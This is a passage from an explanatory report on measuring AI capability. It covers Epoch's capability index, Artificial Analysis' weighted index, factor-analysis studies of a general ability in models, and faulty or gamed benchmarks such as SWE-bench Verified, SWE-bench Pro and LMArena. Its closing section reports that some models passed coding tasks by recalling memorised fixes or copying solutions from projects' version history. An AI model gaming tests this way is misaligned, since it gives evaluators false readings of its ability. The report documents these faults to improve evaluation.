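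Over the whole period studied, the best models gained 0.55 units a year. The paper's main text converts this into a time horizon that doubles about every 5 months, but a footnote gives 4 months. By the formula above, a gain of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, in a year, so it doubles about every 4.1 months, which matches the footnote. The difference between the two figures is smaller than the uncertainty in the trend itself. The 95% confidence interval for the annual gain runs from 0.45 to 0.67, which corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months.

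### A weighted average instead of a fitted scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, has an aggregate index of its own, and its method is much simpler. It runs each model on a fixed set of benchmarks and takes a weighted average of the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks for version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, in four categories that each count for a quarter:

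| Category | Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (office workflows across several apps) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode (changes to existing software) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks on the command line) | 15% |
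| | CritPt (research-level physics) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall, with credit for not inventing answers) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% |

This approach has two advantages over Epoch's. Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself under the same conditions, whereas many of the scores that Epoch collects come from different organisations using different harnesses. It also runs every test on every model, so it doesn't need a statistical model to fill gaps, and readers can work out exactly why one model ranks above another.

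The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can decide the ranking. For example, one model might score 70 in coding and 50 in each of the other three categories, while another scores 50 in coding and 60 in the rest. With equal weights, the second model leads by 57.5 to 55. If coding counts for 40% and each of the others for 20%, the first leads by 58 to 56. A software company might sensibly prefer the second set of weights, but neither set is the correct one for measuring intelligence.

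Even converting a single result into a percentage can involve a choice. Scores on AA-Briefcase are Elo ratings, like those in chess, based on comparisons of models' work. Only the differences between ratings have meaning. To get a percentage, the company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A model rated 1,000 therefore gets 25% on this component, which adds 3.75 points to its total. If the company divided by 1,500 instead, the same work would add 5 points.

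A weighted average also changes whenever its set of benchmarks does, and Artificial Analysis changed the set several times in 2026. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 replaced tests the leading models had mastered, and that those models then scored 50 or below. In June, Artificial Analysis shifted the index towards longer practical tasks in version 4.1, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 60. On 4 September, it released version 4.2, removing GPQA Diamond as saturated and adding AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 followed days later, with a harder Terminal-Bench and a new benchmark, AutomationBench-AA. Claude Fable 5 scored 50 on this version, according to Artificial Analysis.

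Fable 5's score had fallen by ten points in three months, although the model was no less capable. For example, if a benchmark with a 10% weight, on which a model scores 95%, is replaced by one on which it scores 35%, the model's total falls by six points. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, three points ahead of Fable 5 on the same version, but it would appear seven points behind if compared with Fable 5's June score of 60.

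Scores can also move the other way. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gave the same model 57 on version 5. Comparing models therefore requires figures from a single version, and following progress over several years would require running the old models again on the new tests. Epoch's method largely avoids this problem because it estimates how hard each benchmark is, so a low score on a newly added hard benchmark doesn't automatically lower a model's overall score.

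Scores depend on the settings as well as the version. Astra scores 57 at maximum reasoning effort and 43 at low effort. That 14-point gap is more than twice the six-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol that Artificial Analysis announced when Astra came out.

### The choice of benchmarks

Epoch's choice of benchmarks affects the index much as weights would, although Epoch does not set any by hand. C measures whatever ability best explains scores on the benchmarks in the collection. Ho and colleagues concede that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and leaves out much economically useful work. If Epoch added ten more mathematics benchmarks, the models best at mathematics would tend to move up. If no benchmark tests an ability, such as remembering last week's conversation, that ability cannot affect the index.

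Anthropic adapted Epoch's code to build its own version of the index for internal use, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the institute. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so Anthropic's figures are not comparable with Epoch's, although both indexes have the same name and use almost the same formula.

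Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order, so swapping one of those Epoch AI compared for another would probably change the overall ranking little. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch also gives this agreement as its reason for using a single factor. But the finding covers only the kinds of task that people have already turned into benchmarks, and abilities that are hard to test may well follow a different pattern.

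Users who disagree with the selection of benchmarks can in principle make their own, since the code is public. Ho and colleagues suggest giving more weight to benchmarks one trusts, and when Epoch launched the index, it planned to let people pick a subset. The main limit is data, because any new selection needs enough models with scores on several of its benchmarks to link them on a common scale.

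### What a single number leaves out

Two models with the same ECI can have different strengths, as the results for Claude and Gemini show, and a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160, and less well elsewhere. The separate index, if one exists, is more useful for choosing a model for a particular job. The general index is more useful for questions about overall progress, where differences between fields may average out.

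*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. The papers have few tasks in common, but the ECI made it possible to estimate how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, but most of the dates behind this figure are estimates because many papers do not give the dates of their tests. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

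### Points without a natural unit

The median gap of 10.45 points has no direct meaning, so Gringras and Salahshoor compare it with the difference between two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so the gap is about 1.3 times the difference between them. This gives people who have used both models some idea of its size, though probably a vague one.

Points can also be translated back into scores on particular benchmarks. In a table by Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of about 139 and solves 8% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini has 142 and solves 19%. Epoch also noted that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, Claude Fable 5.2's lead of 24 points over GPT-5 would mean a horizon about 28 times as long, but Epoch doesn't claim that it holds for later models.

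Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point gain always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 8 for ARC-AGI and a little over 2 for WeirdML. The equal steps depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. If Epoch stretched the upper part of the scale and adjusted the curve to match, the formula would predict exactly the same scores. The models would keep the same ranking, but a steady rise might become an accelerating one. Claims about which model is ahead are therefore safer than claims about how much faster progress has become.

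### The two ends of the scale

The index's estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which are also the ones that separate the best models. Suppose the leading model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. That one score can't determine the benchmark's slope, so its difficulty could be about 169 if the slope matches ARC-AGI's, or about 199 if it matches WeirdML's. When a later model reaches 50%, that benchmark alone would give it an ECI of about 169 or 199, depending on the slope.

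Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The estimates improve once some models do well. Epoch then refits everything, which can slightly shift the values of older models that nobody has retested. The intervals in the Bayesian version at least show readers that the estimates are uncertain. Epoch also requires every model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where benchmarks are most informative.

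No finite capability gives a score of exactly 100% in the formula, so Epoch lowers perfect scores to 99.9%, and raises zeros to 0.1%, before it fits the statistical model. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of replacement score can matter because small differences near 100% correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99% puts a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 33 points above, and 99.99% puts it 44 points above. If a model answers all of 100 questions correctly, nobody can tell which of the three is closest to the truth. The model's other scores limit the error, but the problem probably affects the best models most, because they are likely to have more perfect scores.

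### Errors that every benchmark shares

Combining many benchmarks helps when their errors are independent. If test items from one benchmark leak into a model's training data, the model will score higher on that benchmark than its other results predict, and the discrepancy may reveal the leak. But if the developer has trained on material close to all the benchmarks, and the model gains the equivalent of 5 index points on each, its scores will be exactly those the formula predicts for a model that really is 5 points more capable. No discrepancy appears in that case, and adding more benchmarks with the same weakness would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

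Epoch cites some evidence that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for particular benchmarks more aggressively than other companies do. If so, the index makes open-weight models look closer to the leading proprietary models than they are.

Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which stops companies from reporting only their best results but doesn't correct for models already trained for the tests. The index's agreement with METR's time horizons is somewhat reassuring, but a company could raise both figures by training heavily on test-like programming tasks. Artificial Analysis has responded by giving held-out sets more weight. This protects against leaked questions, but not against training on millions of similar ones, as the history of ARC-AGI showed.

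## Whether benchmark scores reveal one general ability

Epoch's index describes each model with a single number, which works well only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the rest. Human test scores follow this pattern, as Charles Spearman observed in 1904 and later studies confirmed in many populations. In people, the average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor, g, that contributes to every test. Several research groups have looked for a similar factor in AI scores and found a strong one, but they disagree about what causes it and how many other factors there are.

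### How to extract a factor

Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle solving. Vocabulary scores correlate at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.56 with puzzles. In Spearman's model, each score depends partly on g and partly on something that only that test requires. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles fit all three correlations, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that g accounts for. The shares here are 81%, 64% and 49%, so g accounts for about 65% of the variation across the three tests.

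This proves little by itself, because three loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test can show that the model is wrong. If a memory test has a loading of 0.6, its correlation with puzzles should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. If the correlation is 0.7 instead, memory and puzzles have something in common besides g, and the researcher needs a second factor.

Extra factors always improve the fit, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. In *parallel analysis*, they fill tables of the same size with random numbers and keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in 95% of the random tables.

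Some studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of all the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. This sum is called the first component. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, it captures (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation. That is 55% for ten tests with correlations of 0.5, and 25% for four unrelated tests. Because the percentage depends on the number of tests, results from different studies are hard to compare. Comparison is even harder because some studies report a share of all the variation in the scores, while others report a share of only the variation that the tests have in common.

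### Cause or summary

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that produces the pattern. Spearman believed in such a capacity and called it mental energy. Later psychologists have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a particular network within it. Two findings support taking g seriously. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other, and g predicts education, job performance and health.

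Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate positively without any general capacity. In a simple example, the mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes. Each test draws on a random 50 of them, and a person's score is their sum. Two tests will typically share about 25 processes, half of what each uses, so their correlation will be about 0.5, as in real data. A dozen such tests would yield a strong general factor, although almost certainly no process would be common to all twelve.

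Another alternative, mutualism, proposed in 2006, holds that abilities that start out unrelated help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. By adulthood the two abilities are correlated, even though they have no common cause.

Factor analysis cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because all of them can produce the same correlations. The fact that g predicts job performance doesn't settle the question either. In Thomson's model, a high general score means that many of a person's processes work well, which would also help in most jobs.

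### Twelve tests and 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in the scores of models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. They chose 12 tests and grouped them under four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge.

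All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, much higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four separate abilities under a general factor, but that structure did not fit. It produced some negative variances, which are impossible. After trying other structures, they settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples.

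The individual correlations suggest why grouping the tests by four human abilities worked poorly. Ilić and Gignac classed both a set of elementary mathematics problems and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, as reasoning tests. HellaSwag had a correlation of only 0.45 with the mathematics problems, but 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they classed as a reading test.

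The correlations are high partly because AI tests can be very long. A model doesn't tire after 10,000 questions, so luck has little effect on its score, whereas luck weakens the correlations between short human tests. The AI tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery. Neither reason seems to be enough to explain the high correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest AI tests was still 0.63, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 among the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence test.

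The models also ranged in size from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to well over 80 billion. Such a wide range raises the correlations between test scores. In a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, reading and arithmetic scores would correlate more closely across the whole school than within any single class, because older pupils do better at both. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

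### How much of the factor is size

Increasing a model's size seems to raise its scores. In an experiment that Ilić and Gignac cite, researchers built versions of Google's PaLM 2 in four sizes and ran them on 27 tests. Scores rose with size, though more on some tests than others.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, estimates how much of the correlation between task scores remains among models of equal size. Kearns used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A model that scores 60% when the curve predicts 50% has a *residual* of 10 points. The average correlation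 between tasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for the residuals.

So size accounts for some of the pattern, but models that do unusually well for their size on one task still tend to do so on others. The amount and quality of the training data, which the number of parameters doesn't capture, may explain much of what remains. If larger models do better because they have more of some general ability, adjusting for size also removes part of the ability the researcher is looking for.

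In a standard factor analysis in Kearns's thesis, the first factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and Kearns regards it as a stand-in for model size. In his own statistical model, which includes size, the largest factor accounts for only 41%. But his model also rescales the scores, stretching the differences near the top and bottom of the range. When he rescaled the scores and left size out, the first factor also accounted for 41%, so the drop comes from the rescaling, not the adjustment for size.

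*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies or blends of a few base models. A leaderboard with thousands of models therefore contains fewer independent cases than entries. If one base model happens to be good at both mathematics and law, a hundred variants of it will repeat that coincidence.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on answers to individual questions from the same leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark did best overall. Its predictions ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time on answers the researchers had held back, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Separate factors with no general factor also reached 95%, but they could not explain the correlations between benchmarks. Under every structure, some questions remained more closely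 related than the factors could explain.

### Newer models that are better at everything

Parameter counts are of little use for the leading commercial models, because companies rarely publish them. Release dates are public, and they can create a general factor in the same way. In this invented example, four models from 2023 and four from 2026 take three tests:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
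|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 2023 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 2023 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 2026 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| F | 2026 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| G | 2026 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| H | 2026 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

Within each year, all three correlations between the tests are 0. For example, one of the two 2023 models that are good at mathematics is also good at coding, and so is one of the two that are bad at mathematics. Across all eight models, however, every correlation is 0.8, and the first component captures (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or 87%, of the variation. Subtracting each year's average (30 for 2023 and 70 for 2026) brings the correlations back to 0.

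A general ability that improved between 2023 and 2026 could have produced this table, but so could three separate teams collecting mathematics problems, code and legal texts respectively. The general factor is a reliable guide for choosing between an old model and a new one, since every new model beats every old one on every test. But it doesn't help someone choosing among the 2026 models predict a model's score on one test from its score on another.

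### The general factor over time

Krakauer applied this kind of adjustment to 39 well-known models released between 2019 and 2025. Most lacked scores on some benchmarks, but 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks. The first component captured 90% of the variation among these 19. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's straight-line trend over time, the first component captured 77%, and all the correlations were still positive. Most of the general factor therefore remained after the adjustment, unlike in the toy table.

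Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks within each:

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the figures as a rise and fall. In the second period, all the leading companies used larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, companies began to specialise, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 became better than other models at hard mathematics and science.

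There are too few data to establish the fall. The last figure comes from four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with four models and four benchmarks. When he randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, which destroys any real relationship, the first component still captured 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models. The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it comes from just 15 models. Saturation may also contribute to the fall by leaving only small, noisy differences between the best models.

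Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the five core benchmarks. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce about this average even without such a trade-off. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, as these do, each model's residuals add up to about zero. Positive residuals on some benchmarks have to be offset by negative ones on others, so the average correlation has to be about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic with short programming exercises (0.53), which suggests two modest groupings beneath the general factor.

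### Whether tests of paid work measure something separate

Leaderboards increasingly include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools. If these benchmarks measure only what academic tests already measure, a separate column for them is redundant. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, checked this in two ways on the same data and got conflicting answers.

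The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026 and cover 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval, which uses tasks from professional jobs; Terminal-Bench; and two customer service simulations, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Both tests use the 96 configurations that have scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79, and release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor.

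The structural test checks whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. To pass, they all had to load at least 0.40 on the same factor and lower on any others. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line from release date to score and kept the residuals, so a model counts as strong only if it scores higher than expected for its release date. Parallel analysis, used to determine how many factors to keep, kept a single factor for all 12 benchmarks, so the economic ones had no factor of their own and failed the test.

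When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, had a higher loading on that factor (0.69) than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50), so "economic ability" is a doubtful name for it.

The predictive test checks whether several factors forecast an economic score better than one overall index. For GDPval, it works as follows:

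1. Zhu removes the GDPval scores and divides the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, Zhu summarises the other 11 benchmarks in two ways, as a plain average and as three factor scores.
3. On the same four groups, Zhu fits one formula that predicts GDPval from the average and another that predicts it from the three factors.
4. Both formulas predict GDPval for the fifth group, and Zhu records the squared errors. Each group takes a turn as the fifth.

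Three factors can help predict GDPval scores when two models have the same average but different strengths. If one is good at coding and weak on knowledge, and the other is the reverse, a formula based only on the average predicts the same score for both. A formula that uses all three factors can give more weight to the ones that matter more for GDPval.

With ridge regression, a linear method that adds up weighted inputs and discourages extreme weights, the average explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores and the three factors 80.8%. Zhu counts this as a pass, and the gain is small but probably not due to chance. The squared error fell by 0.037 (in units where each benchmark's variance is 1), with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

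The advantage reversed with methods based on decision trees. These methods use cut-offs, such as whether the first factor is above a certain value, to split the models into groups, then predict the group's average score for each model in it. The three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 with a random forest, which averages many such trees, and by 0.18 with gradient boosting, another tree method. Both losses are much larger than the linear gain. Zhu has some reason to trust the linear result more, because tree methods need plenty of data to place their cut-offs well and predicted less accurately than ridge regression even from the plain average. But the analysis plan had not specified a method, and the result depends on which one is used.

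Both tests can be right, because structure too weak to stand out from random data can still improve predictions slightly. In the original scores, a second factor had to account for as much variation as 1.57 benchmarks to stand out, and it accounted for only 0.91. With ridge regression, three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better, by an average of 0.048, so the improvement isn't specific to economic benchmarks. The result is evidence that the 12 benchmarks measure more than one thing, but not that work-like tasks require a separate ability. To test that, Zhu would have had to remove all four economic benchmarks at once and predict them from the other eight. In the test Zhu ran, the formula for GDPval could still use the other three economic benchmarks.

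### What 96 configurations can support

The study is smaller than the figure of 421 suggests. Three of the economic benchmarks have scores for fewer than 125 configurations each, so the 96 are the ones that Artificial Analysis chose to run on everything, not a random sample of models. However, they cover 89 different models, so very few are duplicates, and the predictive gain was almost the same when Zhu used one configuration per model.

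This sample is large enough to establish that the scores have one dominant dimension, since the first factor far exceeds anything in random data, but too small to measure how much of that dimension is due to release date. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. With one configuration per model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points after the adjustment. Rescaling the percentage scores, much as Kearns did, raised the starting share to 91.8%, whereas in his data it had lowered the share. Because these results depend so much on technical choices, no single percentage is a trustworthy measure of how general AI ability is.

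The number of factors is just as unstable. Zhu reports that Burnell and three co-authors found three factors in 2023, in an earlier study than their Google DeepMind proposal, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026. The main results side by side are:

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and co-authors, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller |
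| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Separate abilities are much harder to detect with five benchmarks than with 44. The result also depends on the stopping rule, which determines how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used a more lenient rule than parallel analysis. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis keeps one factor, while another standard criterion keeps four. The studies find that one dimension is much larger than the rest and differ mainly in how small a dimension they count, so they don't really contradict each other about the models.

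### What follows from a strong first factor

A strong first factor justifies ranking models by a single number when a rough order is enough. A model's overall standing also allows a fair guess at a score nobody has measured yet, since the average of 11 benchmarks explained about three quarters of the variation in a twelfth. The guess is more reliable for comparing models of different sizes or generations than for comparing close rivals released in the same month, which are often the models a buyer is choosing between.

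The factor could result from a single reasoning skill that improves with training, from overlapping collections of narrow skills, as in Thomson's theory, or from companies spending more on every subject at once. It is therefore not evidence of a common mechanism. More leaderboard scores are unlikely to distinguish between these explanations, but experiments could. A developer might train copies of one model on additional mathematics and check whether they also improve at law and coding. Hardy and colleagues find some signs that abilities can change separately, since certain kinds of additional training are associated with higher scores on some benchmarks and lower scores on others.

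A factor also describes differences between models, not how much ability any of them has. Ilić and Gignac found a very strong general factor in the scores of the models they studied, but on average those models solved only 18% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K.

Finally, as with Epoch's index, the factor covers only the kinds of task in the battery. Ilić and Gignac call theirs "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", partly because none of their 12 tests involved spatial reasoning and partly because high scores may reflect learned expertise. Zhu left out the only benchmark that uses images, because too few models had taken it. A high score on the factor is a reason to expect a good score on another written test, but researchers would have to measure other kinds of ability directly.

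## How public benchmarks and leaderboards have been gamed or found faulty

Factor studies and aggregate indices use published scores, so they cannot be more accurate than those scores. Two of the most cited sources of scores for language models turned out to have serious faults: SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and LMArena, a website where the public votes on answers.

### SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs

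People who use open-source software report bugs in public posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue usually adds tests to check that the new code works. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, turns these records into tasks. A model gets the text of an issue from one of 12 Python projects and the project's code from before the fix, which it has to change to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other checks that everything else still works. The changed code has to pass every test in both sets.

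Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers assigned to each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported their score on it with almost every new model. After big early gains, the highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

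OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each task and that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests require details that the issue doesn't mention. One test requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a model fails if it solves the problem but gives its function another name. In another 26, the tests check for features that the issue doesn't describe. For example, one task describes a single issue in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three issues because the programmer's original fix resolved all three at once.

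OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found hard, which are more likely to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are still 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

Some models had information that the tasks didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in a later version. If memorized information like this explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score.

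OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about every task, trying different prompts over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fix given only the task's ID number. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

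Faulty tests lower scores and memorised fixes raise them, but these errors don't simply cancel out. When a test requires a name that the issue doesn't mention, a model that has memorised the original fix can pass, while a more skilled model that hasn't memorised it fails. As models solve more of the sound tasks, a growing share of the remaining ones are faulty, so further gains may reflect memorisation more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

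### The replacement had the same fault

The data company Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro with longer and more realistic tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public set as 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

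OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how it reached this figure. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Many tasks again had overly strict tests or left out requirements. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

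By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task and passed every weakly tested one would score about 75%. The record was 80.3%, so the leading model had probably passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' version history.

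Both benchmarks have these faults because programmers wrote the issues and tests for each other. They could settle details in discussion, and they wrote tests to check one particular solution, not every possible one, so tasks taken from real work can still be graded unfairly.

### LMArena: ratings from votes

LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has no answer key that could be faulty. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models labelled only A and B, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

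A simple win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports rankings. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1300 and B has 1200, A's probability of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. With a 20-point lead, it is only 53%. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. It can likewise compare models that have never been matched against each other, through opponents they share.

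### Publishing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests. It found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, release the one they liked best and keep the other scores private. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

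Publishing only the best rating from several versions of a model raises the expected rating even if the versions are equally good, because every rating is partly luck. Suppose each version has a true rating of 1200, but its votes put it at 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A single version has an expected rating of 1200. With two versions, the better rating is 1190 only if both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected published rating is ¼ × 1190 + ¾ × 1210 = 1205.

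In practice, the errors roughly follow a bell curve. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The expected gain from publishing only the best score is then:

| Equally good versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
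| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues give much higher but inconsistent figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It added that the bias disappears as new votes come in. That is true of gains due to luck, since a gain of 14 points shrinks to about 3.5 if the model gets another 9,000 votes after its release.

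Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can choose to publish the higher score.

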